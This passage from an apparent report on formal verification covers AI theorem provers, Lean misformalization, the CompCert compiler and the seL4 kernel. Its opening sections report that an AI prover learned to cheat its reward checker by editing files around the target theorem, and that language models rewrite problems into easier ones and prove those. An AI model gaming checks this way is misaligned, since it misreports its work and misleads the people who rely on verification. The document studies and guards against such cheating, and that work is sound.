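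The evidence from training itself is much clearer for a prover from the Chinese company Meituan. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's success rate rose sharply around step 80 of training. The checker confirmed that each file compiled and contained the target theorem, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem, and the model had learned to cheat through those edits.

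The team wrote a small program that parses each proof and checks its structure for such changes. They then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward. They compared the cheating model with the retrained one on 1,024 training problems.

| Checks passed | Cheating model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| File also contains the target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
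| Proof also passes the new inspection | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The cheating model looked far better than the retrained model under the old checks, but the retrained model produced many more valid proofs. The retrained model still cheated, since the new inspection rejected 203 of its proofs that had passed the old checks.

Comparator would be a stricter check, but it is slow. In October 2025, Böving timed it at 20 seconds for a proof about an Erdős problem. He guessed that training needs an answer within about a second, because expensive processors sit idle while the checker runs. Users asked him for a faster mode that would trust Mathlib instead of rechecking it. He resisted, because people would no longer know what passing Comparator meant. Rute replied that developers need some fast tool, even an unofficial one, because otherwise they would unknowingly train models to exploit Lean's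 front end.

Both concerns are reasonable, and a fast checker under a different name would address them. Developers could use it during training and run Comparator on a sample of the proofs it accepts. A rise in the share that Comparator rejects would reveal cheating earlier than a sudden jump in the success rate would.

### A bet on whether experts would notice

In 2026, a researcher in formal methods and security and a programmer who writes and reviews extensions to Lean made a public bet of $256 about how far such cheating could go. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes a false AI-written Lean proof that passes Comparator and takes at least 48 hours to expose. At least two experienced Lean programmers must also have spent time examining and discussing it. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement. The loser gives the money to a charity the winner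 chooses.

Both expect AI systems to find more soundness bugs in Lean and use them to cheat. The researcher thinks commercial pressure makes this almost inevitable, since formal proof is ideal for reinforcement learning, which keeps producing models that cheat. Work in security has also taught him to distrust claims that a system is safe. For example, attackers have corrupted data by exploiting the physics of memory chips, which no proof about software had taken into account.

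The programmer doubts that a false proof would survive two days of expert attention. Code that interferes with Lean has to use a few distinctive commands, which a text search can often find. An exploit of the kernel must also appear in the exported file, which experts can examine in many ways without running the author's code. The Collatz exploit, for example, fails when written out as ordinary Lean source. He worries most about volume, because a model can hide a small exploit in a hundred million lines.

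The Collatz case is weaker evidence for the programmer's side than it might seem. Reviewers had an obvious reason to suspect a short file that supposedly settled a famous problem, and the proof's author did not try hard to hide the trick. A false proof of a statement that mathematicians already believe would attract less scrutiny, especially if it were millions of lines long. The bet also counts only deceptions that someone exposes, so the researcher would not win if a false proof fooled everyone for the whole year.

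The programmer concedes that his case is weakest on errors in the trusted statement. Such an error would count under the terms of the bet even if Lean had no bug.

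## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

If a formal statement doesn't say what was meant (a misformalization), a valid proof of it still passes every check described so far, even when the author is honest and several independent kernels accept the proof.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A function that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

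Other plausible specifications have similar gaps. LambdaClass gives the example of a proof that a sorting function preserves the length of its input, which does not show that the output is sorted. Proving both that the length is preserved and that the output is sorted does not help much either.

| Specification | Bad program that meets it | Its output for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return the empty list | [] |
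| The output is as long as the input | Return the input unchanged | [3, 1, 3] |
| Both of the above | Replace every number with 0 | [0, 0, 0] |
| The output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, ignoring repeats | Keep one copy of each number | [1, 3] |

The usual solution is to require that the output be in order and be a permutation of the input, meaning that each number occurs equally often in both. Only one list meets both conditions, so the specification now determines the output.

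The specification still leaves out much of what people want from a sorting program. A program that tried every arrangement until it found one in order would satisfy it. For 20 numbers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and a computer that tested a billion per second could need 77 years. The program could also use more memory than any machine has. It could leak information about the data to anyone who can time it, since some sorting methods finish sooner when the list is nearly in order. If the program sorts employees by age, the specification does not settle the order of two people of the same age. The programmer can add any of these requirements, but cannot tell from a successful proof that one is missing.

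### When 2 minus 3 is 0

A statement can also be wrong because a familiar symbol has an unfamiliar meaning. Lean's functions must return a value for every input. The natural numbers do not include −1, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 in natural-number subtraction. Division by zero also gives 0, and division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0.

The equation (a − b) + b = a is true for integers but false for natural numbers in Lean, because Lean's natural-number subtraction returns 0 when the result would be negative. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 0 + 3, which is 3 rather than 2. The two versions look the same except for the declared type of a and b. Truncated subtraction can also make a claim provable that is false in ordinary arithmetic. For example, Lean can prove that two different natural numbers can have a difference of 0, since 2 − 3 = 0.

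*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. An AI system translated a textbook claim into Lean almost word for word. The claim was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. However, Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 for faithfulness.

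Sometimes the meaning of a formal statement even depends on the answer. If a problem asks a solver to fill in the value of 1/2 × 2, the type of the numbers in Lean may depend on the answer given. The solver can then prove that the value is 1, using fractions, or that it is 0, using natural numbers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, says the project now fixes the type of each answer in advance to prevent this.

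### Kinds of misformalization

Contributors to the DeepMind collection have found and fixed 291 misformalizations in it. Apart from the first row, the examples below come from there.

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory hypotheses | A theorem about every number that is below 3 and above 5 | No such number exists, so any conclusion is provable |
| Wrong definition | A polynomial "has odd coefficients" if all its coefficients are odd, including the zeros above its highest power | No polynomial fits the definition, since 0 is even |
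| Wrong quantifier | Certain graphs must exist on any given set of vertices, instead of on some suitable set | A set with too few vertices refutes the claim |
| Missing condition | Two fairly large sets of numbers up to N must have a composite sum, for every N instead of every large enough N | The claim fails at N = 1, where the only sum is 2 |
| Misplaced bracket | A limit applies to the claim "f(n)/n is infinite" instead of to f(n)/n | The statement no longer concerns the growth of f |

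Errors that make a statement false or unprovable waste people's time, but people often discover them when they try to prove the statement. Contradictory hypotheses are more dangerous because they make the statement easy to prove.

According to *Formal Conjectures*, 252 of the 291 errors arose in translating an informal text that was accurate and explicit. Of these, 140 misrepresented the text, for example by leaving out a hypothesis or using the wrong quantifier. Another 103 came from overlooking how Lean treats numbers and other types, and nine came from Lean's syntax. The other 39 came from the informal text, which relied on unstated conventions, contained a copying mistake or, in one case, was mathematically wrong.

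### Easier versions of Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website that lists the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. AI companies have made these problems a popular test, and whether an AI system has solved one can now depend on how the problem is worded.

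Problem 728 concerns natural numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. The original text asked for solutions in which a and b are both greater than εn, and a + b exceeds n by more than C·log n, for given positive numbers ε and C. If ε is less than 1, choosing b = n and a large enough a gives a trivial solution, because a + b − n then equals a and both products are a!·n!. The corrected problem also puts an upper limit on a + b, so a can no longer be arbitrarily large.

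In January 2026, Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for this problem. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem recognized as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution in the literature. The claim is interesting only for the corrected problem, because the substitution above is enough to prove the literal text.

Boris Alexeev had earlier used Aristotle to prove a Lean statement of problem 124. The statement contained an unintended hypothesis, but the proof did not need it. The bigger difficulty was that Erdős and his co-authors had posed a harder version of the problem elsewhere. Alexeev concluded that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem, but not "the" version.

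The choice of version also affects how people count successes. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, which *Formal Conjectures* describes as nine Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and they count only four of these as unambiguously resolved. Whether one of the others is resolved depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The system settled two of the three parts of another, and only a variant of the last. None of this implies an error in the nine proofs.

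OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof raises a similar question about a much more famous problem. The official description gives four alternative statements, A to D, and OpenAI says it proved C and D. It used a Lean statement already in the DeepMind collection and adapted only technical details such as notation, so it had little chance to choose convenient wording. But the result concerns a fluid with a smooth external force acting on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats this force as the main issue and sees the company's decision not to claim the million-dollar prize as a sign of doubt. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". His opinion on what the description meant should count for more than a guess about why OpenAI did not claim the prize.

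### Error rates in existing collections

A statement that compiles and has passed review can still be wrong. DeepMind's team audited 100 statements chosen at random from those in its collection that were not open problems, and found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals. Four were unprovable as written. Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial proof. The team regards 14 per cent as a lower bound on the error rate. The three weakened statements matter most to someone deciding whether to believe a claimed proof, because only they would let a solver claim more than it had proved.

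*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) reports that audits of other benchmarks have also found missing and added hypotheses in statements that compile. The informal statements can also be faulty. Of the 227 textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues collected, 18 were false as written or had lost necessary context when the team extracted them.

### How faithfully AI systems translate statements

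Zhang and colleagues tested AI systems on these statements, which come from university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra. Each system had to translate every statement into Lean, without a proof. If a translation compiled, two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared it with the original and graded it from 0 to 10. It counted as faithful if both judges gave it at least 9. Only GPT-5.2 judged the translations by the two newest models.

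| System | Translations that compiled | Translations accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 as an agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, single attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, single attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Models built to translate statements into Lean scored only 10 to 14 per cent, and models built to write proofs scored about 5 or 6 per cent.

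The GPT-5.2 agent could compile its drafts and revise them in response to Lean's error messages. This feedback alone raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203, but the number accepted as faithful rose only from 45 to 127. An agent that keeps editing until the errors disappear can change the statement's meaning. Among runs with feedback, 83 per cent of those with one or two steps gave a faithful translation, compared with 11.5 per cent of those with 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements also need more steps, so a long run signals a higher risk of error but has not been shown to cause it.

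In one of the agent's failures, the textbook gives two conditions for a function to have a logarithm: it is never zero, and its values do not wind around zero along any loop. The agent's version of the second condition required this for only at least one loop. Such a loop always exists, so the Lean version amounted to the false claim that every function without zeros has a logarithm.

An expert agreed with 67 of the judges' 70 acceptances in a random sample of the agent's work. The judges were less reliable when they rejected a translation, and three reviewers considered 13 of the agent's 67 rejected translations faithful. The team also tested Aristotle on a smaller sample. The two judges agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 of 59 translations, compared with 45 for LeanScorer, an automatic scoring method from 2025.

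Most rejections of the newest models' translations were probably mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2. It rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review, also by AI models, found translation errors in only four of them. Mistaken rejections should make up a larger share of the total as bad translations become rarer. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good translations and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of bad ones. If 10 of 1,000 translations are bad, the judge rejects nine of these along with 99 good ones, so only 8 per cent of its rejections are correct. If 300 are bad, 79 per cent of its rejections are correct.

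The new models' true error rate is still unknown. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. The textbooks are also available online, so the statements may have been in both models' training data.

These scores concern mathematics, where a textbook sentence usually contains most of what the formal version needs. Software requirements are often much less complete. "Sort this list" does not cover repeated entries, ties, time or memory, so a specification can match the request exactly and still leave out something the user needs.

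### When one system writes both the statement and the proof

If a proof fails, a system that writes the statement it has to prove can weaken that statement until a proof succeeds. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that instead, without proving that the two are equivalent. This need not be deliberate deception, unlike the substitutions that Comparator catches.

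Honest misunderstandings are also harder to notice when the same author writes both the statement and the proof. A model that forgets about truncated subtraction in a specification may well repeat the mistake in the program. If different people or systems write the statement and the proof, a proof that is impossible or suspiciously easy gives them a reason to compare what they meant.

Some projects separate writing the formal statement from proving it. In *Lean Eval*, the benchmark run by Lean's developers, problem setters write each statement once in a protected file, and solvers submit their proofs in other files. For Erdős problem 367, Alexeev let the AI system Aristotle complete the proof but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against AI exploits, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends the same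 division of labour, with the verifier checking the answer and a human checking the question.

A statement written before the proof is better still, because nobody can have adjusted it to fit. In 2026, mathematicians confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, against a statement that was already in the DeepMind collection. But an old statement may still contain a mistake, so someone has to read it.

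### What Lean's axiom report shows

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by earlier theorems in its proof. Most of Mathlib rests on the three standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets authors treat related objects as equal. For example, one can build the fractions from pairs of integers and use this axiom to show that the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) give the same fraction.
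- `Classical.choice` produces a member of any type that is known to have one, without a method for finding it. Together with the other two, it implies that every proposition is either true or false.

The three standard axioms are ordinary principles of modern mathematics, so their presence in an axiom report is no cause for concern. If the report contains `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing. Adamczewski and Bloom accept only proofs that use no axioms beyond the standard three, which also excludes `Lean.ofReduceBool`, an axiom that `native_decide` can introduce.

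The axiom report does not list a theorem's hypotheses, because they are part of its statement. Someone could state a theorem that assumes Fermat's Last Theorem and concludes Fermat's Last Theorem. Its proof is the function that returns its input unchanged, which uses no axioms. In a real project, such an assumption may be less obvious, for instance if a definition includes it among the properties an object must have.

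The report also doesn't reveal a wrong definition. If an author defines "odd" as n = 2k, every theorem about odd numbers can still have a clean report. So can a proof about the sorting function that always returns the empty list.

### How people review a statement

The most direct check is to read the statement and all the definitions it depends on. LambdaClass advises readers to find the hypotheses and the conclusion, translate them into plain English, and ask whether the result is plausible and interesting. For the theorem about matrices, a reader must also know or look up how Mathlib defines an inverse. A statement that uses only well-known Mathlib definitions is therefore much easier to review than one that introduces its own.

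The reviewer must understand both Lean and the subject. Of the 68 conjectures in the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, 50 came from the DeepMind collection and an AI pipeline translated the other 18. Few people are better placed than Bloom to know what an Erdős problem means, and he reviewed each of the 18 himself.

AI models can help with this work. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives a prompt for finding changed assumptions, number ranges, quantifiers and definitions. The model receives only the informal problem and the Lean statement, and may answer "uncertain" if it lacks a definition. This matters because a model that guessed what "inverse" means could easily approve the faulty theorem about matrices.

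Another way to check a definition is to prove facts that should follow if it is right. The polynomial 1 + x has odd coefficients, but no one could prove this from the faulty definition above, and anyone who tried would soon see why. More than a third of the statements in the DeepMind collection are tests and basic facts of this kind. A single example that satisfies all of a theorem's hypotheses shows that they don't contradict each other.

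Reviewers can apply the same idea to a specification by testing it on examples. A specification for sorting should accept [1, 3, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 3] and reject [], [0, 0, 0] and [1, 3]. These four tests would expose every faulty specification in the table above.

DeepMind's team also has AI provers try to prove and disprove the statements in its collection. When a prover succeeds, it usually reveals a misformalization. Similarly, in *Live Lean Triathlon*, Cao, Qiu and colleagues wrote their benchmark's formal statements by hand, had an AI agent attempt the proofs, and corrected the statements when a failure exposed a mistake. This method works best for statements that are false or far too easy. A statement that differs from the intended one but is about as difficult may go unnoticed for a long time.

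Finally, reviewers can compare independent formalizations of the same claim, as Rute suggested. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations, and an automatic search proved 113 pairs equivalent. The other 70 may also be equivalent, since the search was limited. Such proofs can also correct an AI judge. In nine pairs of translations by the newest models, GPT-5.2 had graded the two translations differently, but Lean then proved them equivalent.

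Equivalent formal versions can still share an error. If the informal text leaves out a condition, as in Erdős problem 728, two careful translators may leave it out too. Different AI models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second translation by a person is a better check than one by another model.

A review can also go out of date. Lean Eval's maintainers check that their statements still compile with two versions of Lean and Mathlib, but not that the statements still mean the same thing. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* notes that many ordinary changes to a program, such as a new side effect or a different form of output, also change its formal specification. Each time, someone has to review the new specification as well as prove that the new program meets it.

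## CompCert, a compiler proved correct

Ordinary compilers contain bugs that can make a compiled program behave differently from what was proved about its source code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes one in the version of GCC in Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1. The compiler mistranslated a function that compares 1 with 255, and the resulting program reported that 1 was greater.

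CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C whose developers have proved in Rocq that its translation preserves the meaning of the source program. It handles almost all of C and produces code for PowerPC, ARM, RISC-V and x86 processors. Xavier Leroy, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, led the project and released the first public version in 2008. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the first proof of a compiler appeared much earlier, in 1967, for a translator of arithmetic expressions, and researchers checked it by machine in 1972 with Stanford LCF.

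### What the theorem states

A compiler needs a specification like any other program. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that CompCert's specification concerns the observable behaviour of the programs it compiles. A program can finish, run forever or "go wrong", which means doing something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Its behaviour also includes a list of the input and output operations it performs.

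It would be too strict to require that the source and the compiled program have exactly the same behaviours. C often lets the compiler choose the order in which to evaluate the parts of an expression, so a source program may have several behaviours of which the compiled program keeps one. A compiler may also remove a division by zero if the program never uses the result, and then the compiled program works where the source would have gone wrong. The theorem allows for both:

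If CompCert compiles a source program S to a program C without reporting an error, and no behaviour of S goes wrong, then every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S.

In symbols, where S ⇓ B means that S can run with behaviour B:

Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe ⟹ for every B, if C ⇓ B then S ⇓ B

Computer scientists call this relation refinement. If someone has proved that S never goes wrong and that all its observable behaviours meet some specification, then the behaviours of C meet it too, because they are all behaviours of S. One proof about the compiler therefore covers every program compiled with it.

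Leroy reached this result by proving the other direction, that if S has a behaviour B that does not go wrong, then C also has B. This is easier to prove because the proof can follow the source program step by step. The two statements are equivalent when both programs are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour. C then has only one behaviour, so it must be the one it shares with S.

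The theorem does not apply to a source program with undefined behaviour. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and compilers exploit them. When Yang and colleagues wrote, several compilers treated x + 1 > x as always true, even though adding 1 to the largest integer produced the smallest one. CompCert defines the result of integer overflow, so its theorem covers programs that overflow, but not programs that follow a null pointer or access memory outside an array's bounds. Engineers have to rule out such errors by other means, such as tools that analyse the source code.

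A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, just as the function that always returns the empty list satisfied the weak specification for sorting. Leroy treats such rejections as a matter of quality, to be settled by testing. To him, the important point is that CompCert never silently produces incorrect code.

Running time is not part of a program's behaviour in this sense. The theorem would still hold if the compiled code took a year to print the right answer, or if its timing revealed a password. In practice, according to the CompCert website, CompCert's compiled code on PowerPC and ARM runs at least twice as fast as code from GCC without optimization, and about 10 to 20 per cent slower than code from GCC 4 with optimization.

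### Twenty passes and one proof

CompCert translates a program in small passes. The documentation for version 3.16, CompCert (2025), lists 20 passes and ten languages, including the source and target languages. Each language has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what its programs do.

| Stage | Languages | What the passes do |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify the C code | CompCert C, Clight, Csharpminor, Cminor | Fix the order of evaluation, make operations that depend on types explicit, and decide which variables need memory |
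| Choose instructions | Cminor, CminorSel, RTL | Select operations that the processor offers and arrange them in a graph |
| Optimize | RTL | Insert the bodies of called functions, calculate constants in advance, and remove repeated or useless work |
| Assign registers | RTL, LTL | Replace an unlimited supply of temporary variables with the processor's few registers and slots in memory |
| Produce assembly code | LTL, Linear, Mach, Asm | Put the instructions in order, lay out the memory for each function call, and write the processor's instructions |

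The proof for each pass is a simulation. It uses a relation between states of the program before the pass and states of the program after it. The proof shows that the two programs start in related states, and that whenever the original takes a step, the new program can take steps that perform the same input and output and leave the two programs in related states. By induction, the new program can match the whole run of the original.

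Choosing the relation takes most of the ingenuity. Suppose a program computes a = x + 1, then b = a × 2, and prints b. The compiler pass that assigns registers can put x, a and b in the same register, R1, because the program never needs two of them at once. If x starts as 3, the program runs as follows before and after this pass.

| Step | Values in the original | Value in R1 | Variable still needed |
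|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x = 3 | 3 | x |
| a = x + 1 | x = 3, a = 4 | 4 | a |
| b = a × 2 | x = 3, a = 4, b = 8 | 8 | b |
| Print b | Prints 8 | Prints 8 | None |

Leroy's relation requires a variable to equal its register only while the program may still read the variable's value. It holds throughout, even after the first calculation, when x is 3 but R1 holds 4. A relation that required every variable to equal its register would fail at that point. If the last line printed b + x instead, x would still be needed after the first calculation, and sharing R1 would break Leroy's relation too. In CompCert, an unproved program chooses the registers and a proved checker examines the choice, and compilation stops if the check fails.

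Some passes delete instructions, so a step of the original program may correspond to no step in the new one. The proof must then rule out the original running forever while the new program stops advancing. Lecture slides from LIP6, a computer science laboratory in Paris, describe how to do this by attaching a measure to each state. The measure must fall whenever a step has no counterpart, and it cannot fall forever. So if the original runs forever, the new program must also take infinitely many steps.

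The proofs for two passes combine easily. Suppose one pass turns a safe program S into I, and the next turns I into C. Every behaviour of I is a behaviour of S, so I is also safe and the theorem for the next pass applies to it. Every behaviour of C is therefore a behaviour of I, and hence of S. Repeating the argument covers all 20 passes. Only the first and last languages appear in the final theorem, so a mistaken definition of a language in between could make a proof fail but could not weaken the result. The intermediate definitions in the Fermat proof were harmless for the same reason.

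At the time of Leroy's article, the development had 42,000 lines of Coq and had taken about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14 per cent of it, the definitions of the languages 10 per cent, and the proofs the remaining 76 per cent. The definition of the source language took 1,100 lines, which is short enough to review but far longer than the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

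### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. This kind of testing is called fuzzing. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the others, the compiler that built it was probably wrong.

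The comparison works only if the C standard gives each test program a single meaning. Csmith must therefore avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, as well as results that depend on choices the standard leaves to the compiler. It analyses the code during generation, discards any fragment that might be unsafe, and wraps risky arithmetic in checks. Each finished program prints a checksum of its global variables, so an error almost anywhere in the calculation is likely to change the output.

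The team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently miscompiled another. GCC's developers gave 25 bugs their highest priority. The team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, whereas the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made many of the same mistakes. The team's suggested explanation is that compilers differ most in their internal languages and that most bugs are in the passes that work on those languages.

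CompCert had bugs too. Version 1.6 miscompiled a function that returned the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right side is either 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1, but the compiled code returned 0. The team found this bug and five like it in the front end, which translated C source code into the language where the proof began. Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to C's rules for converting between integer types.

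Two other bugs involved functions that needed a lot of memory. In one, CompCert wrote a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits available. The formal description of the processor had no limit on this number, so the proof succeeded. The assembler (the program that turns assembly code into machine code) rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted. The team also found a handful of crashes.

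After these repairs, the Csmith team spent about six years of processor time testing the early 2011 development version of CompCert and found no case where it generated wrong code. Every error that they had traced in earlier versions was in an unproved part or in the description of the processor. Csmith found no bugs in the optimizing passes, where the other compilers had many of theirs. This is strong evidence for the proof, though the test programs did not include floating-point numbers, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory.

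### What CompCert's users still have to trust

John Regehr, who took part in the study, later pointed out that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines such assumptions in the most detail. Monniaux and Boulmé went through the official releases and two research versions and traced known bugs to individual changes in the code. The table gives examples from the official releases, most of them taken from their study.

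| Trusted part | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Reading C text and defining its meaning | Gave an array the wrong size; initialized some structures differently from other compilers |
| Description of assembly instructions | Omitted the limit on a number's size; omitted some registers that an operation overwrites |
| Expanding and printing instructions | Copied memory incorrectly on four kinds of processor; printed the operands of a multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order |
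| Assembler and linker | None reported |
| Conventions for working with other compilers' code | Used the wrong type for wide characters on two platforms |
| Axioms about external code | None reported |
| Extraction from Rocq to OCaml | None known to cause wrong code |
| Rocq itself | None known to affect CompCert |

The array bug shows how obscure errors in the front end can be. A program had a global array `t` of three characters. Inside a function, it declared a new `t` of four characters and, on the same line, an array `s` as large as `t`. Under C's rules, `s` should have matched the new `t` and had four characters, but CompCert gave it three. NewReleases' *github AbsInt/CompCert v3.13* records the bug in the type of wide characters. That bug would matter when a program exchanged such characters with a library built by another compiler.

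Most of the bugs were at the other end of the compiler. The proof ends with a data structure that describes assembly code. Unproved OCaml code then expands some of its operations into several real instructions and prints everything as text. One such operation copies a block of memory, and its code has to handle many cases, depending on the size of the block and which registers hold the addresses. A faulty test for whether two registers were the same led CompCert to produce wrong code that assembled and linked without errors.

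Other bugs were harmless when Monniaux and Boulmé described them but could have become serious. Expanded operations often overwrite spare registers, and a Rocq file lists the registers that each operation may overwrite. The list was incomplete for three kinds of processor. CompCert happened to keep nothing important in the unlisted registers. But someone could have added an optimization that kept important values there, proved it correct from the incomplete list, and obtained a compiler that produced wrong programs even though every proof was valid.

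The axioms could in principle lead to errors. CompCert calls OCaml functions, such as the one that chooses registers, and these are represented in Rocq only by axioms that give their types. A function in Rocq always returns the same result for the same input, but an OCaml function can count how often it has run and return the count. One could then prove in Rocq that two calls give equal results, even though the results differ when the program runs. Monniaux and Boulmé could not completely rule this out for the function that chooses registers, but they found no bug of this kind. Extraction, the automatic translation of the proved Rocq code into OCaml, is similarly not known to have caused bugs, though they note that CompCert may be the only major project that uses it, so few other people would have found its faults.

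They also consider it very unlikely that a bug in Rocq has let through a false proof about CompCert. The developers would have had to trigger the bug by accident, and the resulting error would have had to escape testing. Since 2019, users have been able to recheck the entire proof with coqchk. As with soundness bugs in general, this reassurance is weaker for proofs that an AI system has searched for.

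Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that researchers pay too much attention to axioms and extraction and too little to the description of the processor and the final expansion of instructions. None of the bugs they list was in a proved part, and they think systematic testing would catch most bugs in the unproved parts. According to the CompCert project's news, the developers extended the proof to cover the parser in 2014, the type checker in 2015, separately compiled files in 2016, and bit fields (compact structure members) in 2021.

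### Aircraft, reactors and recent changes

In March 2026, CompCert passed qualification for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, carried out the qualification with guidance from Airbus. According to the project, this was the first time developers of critical aviation software could count the use of a compiler as evidence for certification under the relevant standards.

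Developers are still adding features to CompCert and fixing bugs in it. Version 3.16, from September 2025, can produce programs that run at any memory address on three of its processor families, and it optimizes 64-bit arithmetic better. Version 3.17 followed in February 2026. NewReleases' *github AbsInt/CompCert v3.17* lists fixes to the way the unproved front end handled `switch` statements and evaluated constant expressions, so people were still finding errors in the same part of the compiler where Csmith had found them 15 years earlier.

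The French nuclear company Framatome uses CompCert in TELEPERM XS, a platform for systems that shut down reactors or keep them within limits. Berard and Kreckel (2026) describe the process in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, and a program turns the diagram into C. A separate verifier, which shares no code with that program, checks that the C code has the same blocks and connections and runs the blocks in a permissible order. CompCert then compiles the C code. Framatome does not use any of CompCert's unproved extensions to C.

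The generated C code spends much of its time copying signals from one structure to another. CompCert did this copying slowly and with unproved code. Berard and Kreckel report a solution to both problems in Chamois-CompCert, a research version of the compiler. This version merges neighbouring copies, and a proved pass then splits the result into pieces that the processor can copy directly. For example, a suitably aligned copy of nine bytes becomes two copies of four bytes and one of a single byte. The remaining trusted code only has to translate each piece into fixed instructions. In 2022, Monniaux and Boulmé recommended moving such decisions into proved code.

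In a test on real hardware with the specification of an actual safety system, the functions that route input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. They ran 1.9 times as fast when the C code generator also put the signals in a convenient order. Framatome still must do practical and administrative work before it can use the new version in its products. Berard and Kreckel do not expect any proof about the compiler to replace full testing of a reactor's safety system, but they think such a proof could make later changes to part of a diagram easier to justify.

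## seL4, an operating-system kernel proved correct

Even a program that CompCert has compiled correctly depends on the operating system it runs on. The operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug there can corrupt every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, or small kernel, that researchers in Australia proved correct in Isabelle in 2009. It manages memory, threads and messages between programs, and leaves most other work, including device drivers, to ordinary programs. To act on an object, a program needs a capability, a token that identifies the object and what the holder may do with it.

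### Refinement on one system call

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines what each operation does. The executable specification, which a tool translated into Isabelle from a prototype written in Haskell, adds the algorithms and data structures. The third level is the C code, which the team wrote by hand for speed.

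A thread gives up the processor by making the system call "yield", and seL4 then chooses which thread runs next. Suppose thread A yields. Threads A and B have priority 10, C has priority 5, and D cannot run because it is waiting for a message.

| Level | How seL4 chooses | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any thread that can run, or the idle thread, which does nothing | A, B, C or idle |
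| Executable specification | Search the queues from the highest priority down, taking turns within each | B |
| C code | The same search, with arrays and pointers | B |

Each level allows only results that the level above also allows, so each refines the one above. C code that selected D or crashed would break this relation.

Like Leroy for CompCert, the team proved refinement by simulation, using a relation R between abstract and concrete states. For yield, R has to link the abstract set of runnable threads to the queues that hold the same information. The seL4 proof shows that if R holds between an abstract state σ and a concrete state s, and the concrete program can go from s to s′, then the abstract program can go from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between σ′ and s′. Leroy's proofs go in the other direction, matching steps of the more abstract program with steps of the concrete one.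 That would not work for seL4, because the C code does not have to produce every result the abstract specification allows.

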